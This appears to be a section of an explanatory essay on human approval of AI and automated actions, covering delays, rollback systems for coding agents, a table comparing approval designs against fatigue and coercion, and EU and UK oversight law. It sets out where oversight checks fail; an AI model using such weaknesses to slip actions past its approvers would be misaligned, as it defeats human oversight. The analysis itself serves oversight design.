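A delay between approval and action gives someone else a chance to catch what the approver missed. If the approver misses 86.4% of harmful requests and a check during the delay catches 60% of those, about 35% of all harmful requests still get through. If nobody checks, the delay only postpones the harm. A delay can also give a coerced approver time to withdraw the approval in private.

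For small actions that are easy to undo, Yan suggests a short countdown instead of a prompt. The action goes ahead unless the user cancels it, and the user can undo it afterwards. This avoids interrupting people, but an inattentive user lets everything through, so it would be a bad idea for large payments.

Software can often try out a change before making it permanent. *"Shall We Approve?"* (2026) compares several ways of controlling coding agents. In most of its tests, the system rolled back any command that the approver blocked and told the agent why. YoloFS, another system in the comparison, blocks nothing. It gives the agent a summary of the changes after every command, lets it inspect and undo them, and holds the final result for the user.

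Holding the result for approval lets the user judge the effects of the whole task instead of dozens of separate commands. That would help with opaque commands such as `python3 setup.py`, because the user could see which files had changed. But the user may pay no more attention to a list of 200 changed files than to 200 prompts.

Some actions can't be undone. Rolling back a file system doesn't recall a sent email or make a leaked password secret again, so actions that send information out need a check beforehand. People may also approve more carelessly if they believe they can always undo the result.

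### The designs compared

| Design | Does it reveal fatigue? | Does it reveal coercion? | Does it reduce harm if neither is noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer, risk-ranked requests | No; it leaves fewer decisions to analyse | No | Only if the ranking is good and approvers use the extra attention |
| Automated first review | Yes, if someone compares its decisions with the approver's | Rarely; an unexplained switch to manual approval may be a clue | Yes, if it can block actions and not just ask |
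| Own judgement first | Partly, through instant answers or constant changes of mind | Only if the approver answered before the threat | Perhaps; the evidence is mixed |
| Number matching | Hardly; failed attempts are a weak clue | No | Yes, for logins that the user didn't start |
| Dual authorization | Yes, if both answer independently | Sometimes, when the free approver refuses | Yes, but less when misses coincide |
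| Random choice of approver | Yes, because approvers become comparable | Sometimes, through repeated cancellations | Yes, if the coercer can't try again |
| Delayed or reversible action | Only if someone checks during the delay | Only if the approver can speak or withdraw safely | Yes, if someone acts in time and the action can be undone |

The last four rows are based on reasoning about how the designs work, not on experiments. None of the designs reliably reveals coercion unless the coerced person or someone else objects, so high-risk workflows would still need a duress signal or a private interview. A company could also combine designs to strengthen them, for example by choosing two approvers at random, hiding their answers from each other and holding the payment for a day.

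### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires designers of high-risk AI systems to make sure people can oversee the systems effectively while in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system, and must be aware that they may rely on it too much. The safeguards should match the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it. Article 14 covers high-risk uses such as employment and biometrics, so a payment approval or a coding agent's permission prompt would usually fall outside it.

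The Act also requires a form of dual authorization. When a remote biometric identification system matches someone, for instance by recognising a face on camera, nobody may act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. *Article 14* makes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law.

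According to Recital 73, an explanatory passage of the Act (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya), the two people may work for the same organisation and one may be the system's operator. Separate checks should stop one person from copying the other. But if both look at the same blurred image and already know the system has reported a match, they may well make the same mistake.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them from August 2026 through an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric ones, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

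Under UK data protection law, a decision is "solely automated" if no human was meaningfully involved in it. If the decision also has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation must provide safeguards, such as a way to contest it. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the part of the Data Protection Act that covers law enforcement, has used the same test in full since 5 February 2026.

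The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on this test, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, in March 2026. *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026) lists some of the draft's criteria: the reviewer should act while the decision can still change, have the power to alter it and have suitable training. The law firm Stevens & Bolton concludes that rubber-stamping is not enough. Helping to design the system doesn't count as involvement either, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

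An organisation can easily document a reviewer's training and authority, but those records don't prove that the reviewer read a particular case. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. A coerced reviewer could also meet all three of Leiu's criteria on paper, because a threat doesn't remove their training or their formal power to change the decision.
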